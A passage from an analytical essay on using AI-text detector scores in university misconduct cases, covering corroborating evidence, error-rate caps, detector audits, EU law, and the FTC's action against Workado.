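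1. A language model reads passages that activate a feature to different degrees and describes the feature in at most 20 words.
2. The language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 documents.
3. The team keeps the feature only if the predicted and actual responses have a rank correlation of at least 0.7.
4. A simple classifier adds up the remaining features, each with its own weight, so the software can show which ones raised the score most.

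At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditable version caught 84% of the AI texts in RAID, a public test collection not used for its training. An ordinary detector built from the same language model caught 75%. On texts like the training data, the ordinary detector did better, catching 99% compared with 81% for the auditable version. A 5% false-positive rate is too high for accusing students, so these results do not show that the method is ready for misconduct cases.

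A student with such a report could show that an essay from years ago has the same features. But the list explains why a text resembles AI writing and doesn't establish who wrote it, and evaders could use it to decide what to change. The descriptions are also approximate, since a description can pass the 0.7 test while accounting for only about half of the variation in the ranks. Even the best version wouldn't explain a score from Pangram or Turnitin, because it is a separate detector built on a general language model. Dugan and colleagues instead took apart a trained detector, and the result caught 64.5% of the AI texts in RAID.

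### Corroboration

The case for corroboration is that a score bears on only the first two steps in Schnell's chain of inferences, which are that the text resembles AI writing and that a model produced it. The university needs other evidence that the accused student used a model and that the rules forbade it.

Independent evidence also removes many false accusations. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 950 AI-written essays and 90 human ones. If the university punished every flagged student, 8.7% of its findings would be wrong. Suppose a panel questions all of them and finds against 80% of the AI users and 10% of the honest students. The university would then punish 760 AI users and 9 honest students, so 1.2% of its findings would be wrong.

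That improvement depends on the interview making different mistakes from the detector. If the detector flagged the 90 honest students because they write plainly in a second language, they may also struggle to answer interview questions in it. If the panel found against half of them, it would punish 45 honest students, and 5.6% of its findings would be wrong.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for the police. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because a biometric system has identified that person in recorded footage, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

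The main objection to requiring corroboration is that it can mean two different things. If the other evidence must be sufficient by itself, the score only determines whom the university investigates. If the score can make up for weak evidence, the university needs to know the detector's error rate, and corroboration becomes an error cap. Karr and colleagues want universities to pair any flag with drafting history and to punish only where human judgment supports "a lack of appropriate student effort". Effort is a doubtful test, because a student can work hard with a forbidden tool or write an honest essay quickly.

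### Why a second detector adds little

A panel may be tempted to treat a second detector as the independent evidence. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 10,000 human essays and 9,500 of 10,000 AI essays:

| What the panel relies on | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 9,500 | 95 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 1 | 9,025 | 9,025 |
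| Both, if they share half of their false positives | 50 | 9,200 | 184 |

The second flag makes the evidence 95 times as strong if the errors are independent, but only about twice as strong if half of the false positives are shared. At a base rate of 10%, it raises the chance that a model wrote the essay from 91% to 99.9% in the first case and to 95% in the second.

Real detectors have made the same errors on this scale. In the 2023 test of TOEFL essays, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of 91 human-written essays. If their errors had been independent, their average false-positive rate of 61.3% would have produced at most about three such essays (91 × 0.613⁷).

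The evidence for current products is less direct. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram's and GPTZero's scores both rose with the proportion of long words and academic vocabulary, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35. Some of this could reflect AI rewrites using more of those words. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals, so the study cannot show how often the two share false positives.

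Each of the two detectors missed at least 96% of the humanized AI versions, so at least 92% must have been missed by both. For a text disguised in this way, a low score from a second detector adds almost no reassurance.

### Drafts, questions and signed records

Drafts and revision logs show how a text developed in a particular file. They are good evidence of authorship when they contain false starts, abandoned arguments and notes on sources. But a student can retype a chatbot's answer or ask the chatbot for a rough early version, and an honest student may have little revision history after writing in one sitting or pasting the text in from another program.

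Suppose 80% of honest students and 20% of AI users can produce a convincing draft history. If the chance of AI authorship after a flag is 91%, a convincing history lowers it only to 73%, and failing to produce one raises it to 98%. A panel that trusts the flag this much will therefore find against some students who have convincing histories. Logs are more useful if the university tells students, before they start, to write in a workspace that keeps them. Nearly all honest students will then have a log, and faking one will take more work.

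Oral questioning shows what the student understands now. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose a particular example, where a quotation came from, or what happens to the argument under an unexpected assumption. If the student cannot explain the central argument, the panel has evidence to weigh besides the score. But a student can study a model's essay before the interview, and an honest student can forget the details of work from three months ago.

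Supervised writing shows what a student can do without help and gives the university a sample whose author it knows. A large difference in vocabulary or reasoning between that sample and the submitted essay may be suspicious, but work written in an hour-long exam is hard to compare with work revised over a month. A strong performance under supervision does not prove that the student wrote the earlier essay. Supervised writing is more useful as the assessment itself, because the university then has much less need to establish who wrote the homework.

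**Signed provenance records** are logs with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. As Schnell points out, a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. The software can accurately record a student typing every word of an answer displayed on a phone. A record that includes a model's output can be much better evidence that the student *did* use a model, though the rules may have allowed that.

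### An error cap

Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap. It works like the capped thresholds described earlier: for a maximum false-positive rate α, the university uses the threshold τ that misses the least AI text while satisfying

FPR(τ) ≤ α

where FPR(τ) is the false-positive rate at that threshold. This makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable, because each is judged by how much AI text it misses under the same limit.

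The four detectors in the Chicago audit performed as follows. Each range covers the four language models that wrote the AI passages:

| Detector | Human texts flagged, 0.5% cap | AI texts missed, 0.5% cap | Human texts flagged, 1% cap | AI texts missed, 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.50% | 0.1–0.35% | 1.00% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.55% | 0.8–23% | 1.04% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 100% | 0.71% | 0.2–2.9% |
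| RoBERTa | 0.50% | over 99% | 1.00% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% false-positive cap and still catch nearly all the AI text. GPTZero met it only by flagging nothing, because about 14 human passages scored as high as the AI ones, and any threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed every AI passage. A 1% cap allowed those 14 errors, and GPTZero worked well under it. Originality.ai slightly exceeded both caps.

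Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to test it. One false flag in that sample is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and three of the four detectors had one. To support such a cap, a university would need about 30,000 human texts with no false flags. The 0.5% result is also uncertain, because 10 errors in 1,992 passages are compatible with a true rate of about 0.9%.

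The best argument for a cap is that it makes the university measure the error rate of the detector it relies on. Under the 0.5% cap, Pangram flagged AI passages about 200 times as often as human ones, and few other kinds of evidence in a misconduct case are quantified at all. Jabarian and Imas want regular public audits, like bank stress tests, so that universities can reset thresholds as models and humanizers change.

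The strongest objection to an error cap is that a detector can meet it on one set of texts and fail on the texts the university checks. The Chicago audit included neither student essays nor human drafts edited by a model, so it did not test Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that a strict cap would protect students who use tools such as Grammarly. The results from Karr and colleagues count against that suggestion. Pangram would have met any cap on the older human abstracts, yet it flagged 64% of them after a model had rewritten them. For recent abstracts, raising the threshold from 40% to 60% only reduced the share of rewrites flagged from 85% to 80%. A university that permits AI editing therefore has to include texts edited in permitted ways when it tests whether a detector meets the cap.

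A cap on the error rate per essay also allows more false accusations per student than it seems to. At a rate of 0.5%, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

### The rules applied to the three cases

| Case | Exclusion | Corroboration | Error cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on a long essay | No case without other evidence | Inquiry, but no finding on the score alone | Counts if the cap holds for similar essays |
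| 30% on a thesis with a 20% limit | The thesis goes forward | Inquiry at most | Counts only if very few human theses reach 20% |
| 0% offered in defence | Ignored | The panel considers it, but it does not settle the matter | A false-positive cap does not cover it |

Excluding scores does the most harm in the first case, because a 100% score from a well-tested detector is a good reason to ask for drafts and an explanation. A university that ignores it will miss some easy cases. If the university requires corroboration instead, the inquiry might end with the student explaining the argument well and saying that a model polished the prose. The score and the explanation would then both be right, and the university would only have to decide whether the rules allowed the polishing.

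The 20% limit on theses fails under all three rules if the university applies it automatically. To keep the limit under an error cap, the university would have to run the detector on theses from before ChatGPT and show that almost none reached 20%. Even then, a score of 30% could be much weaker evidence than the average score above the limit. Evaders can also aim for a particular score, as Zheng showed. A supervisor who has discussed the thesis with the student for a year usually has far better evidence than the score. A thesis defence is an oral examination, so a university that bars the student from it because of the score loses its best chance to test the suspicion.

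A score of 0% is the hardest to treat consistently. Exclusion would have kept out Orion Newby's two results of 0%, but also the 100% they were meant to rebut. If a panel considers scores, it should consider the student's as well, bearing in mind that either side can try several detectors and show only the most helpful result. The weight of a 0% depends on how often AI texts receive it, and disguising AI writing makes low scores unreliable before high ones. The Chicago method allows a cap on missed AI text instead of on human text wrongly flagged, but the test would have to include humanized text. A 0% score does not rebut an accusation based on invented references.

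For serious penalties, the strict form of corroboration handles these cases best. Under it, a university opens an inquiry only on a score from a detector that has met an error cap, does not show the panel the score, and requires any finding to be justified without it. This will let some AI users go unpunished, including some whom the detector correctly flagged.

### European law on automated scores

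Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

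The parallel with detectors is close when a university in the EU blocks a thesis because of its detector score, and weaker when an instructor only asks to see drafts. It is unsettled whether the judgment covers either case. Unlike a credit score, which predicts how a person will behave, a detector classifies a text, so a court would have to decide whether that amounts to evaluating the student.

The AI Act is no clearer. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit this category to controlled settings such as supervised exams, and exclude checks of submitted homework or essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration. An AI detector for submitted essays would probably be excluded for the same reason, though the draft's passages on plagiarism do not mention such detectors.

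Other high-risk categories might still cover AI detectors. Systems that evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk if they contribute to a final grade. A detector does not assess what a student has learned, but a university may give a zero because of its score. Systems that evaluate applicants for admission are also high-risk, which could matter for a programme that uses a detector to screen application essays. Adding a human reviewer would not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describes its examples as neither exhaustive nor permanent.

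High-risk status would bring duties of human oversight and a right to an explanation of decisions, but these rules do not yet apply to education. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed their start from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027.

### The Workado case

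In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against Workado over its advertising of an AI detector. Workado claimed that the detector was 98% accurate, and the claim covered all types of text (Federal Register, 2025). According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. If it erred equally often on human and AI text, a flag would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

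The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic writing. The 53% figure therefore does not show how the detector performed on student essays, where it may have done better. The case illustrates why an error cap has to specify comparable texts.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to August 28, 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence", and requires it to keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order applies only to what Workado tells customers, so it does not restrict how universities use detector scores. Whether an accused student could rely on a seller's misleading accuracy claim to overturn a finding is unsettled.
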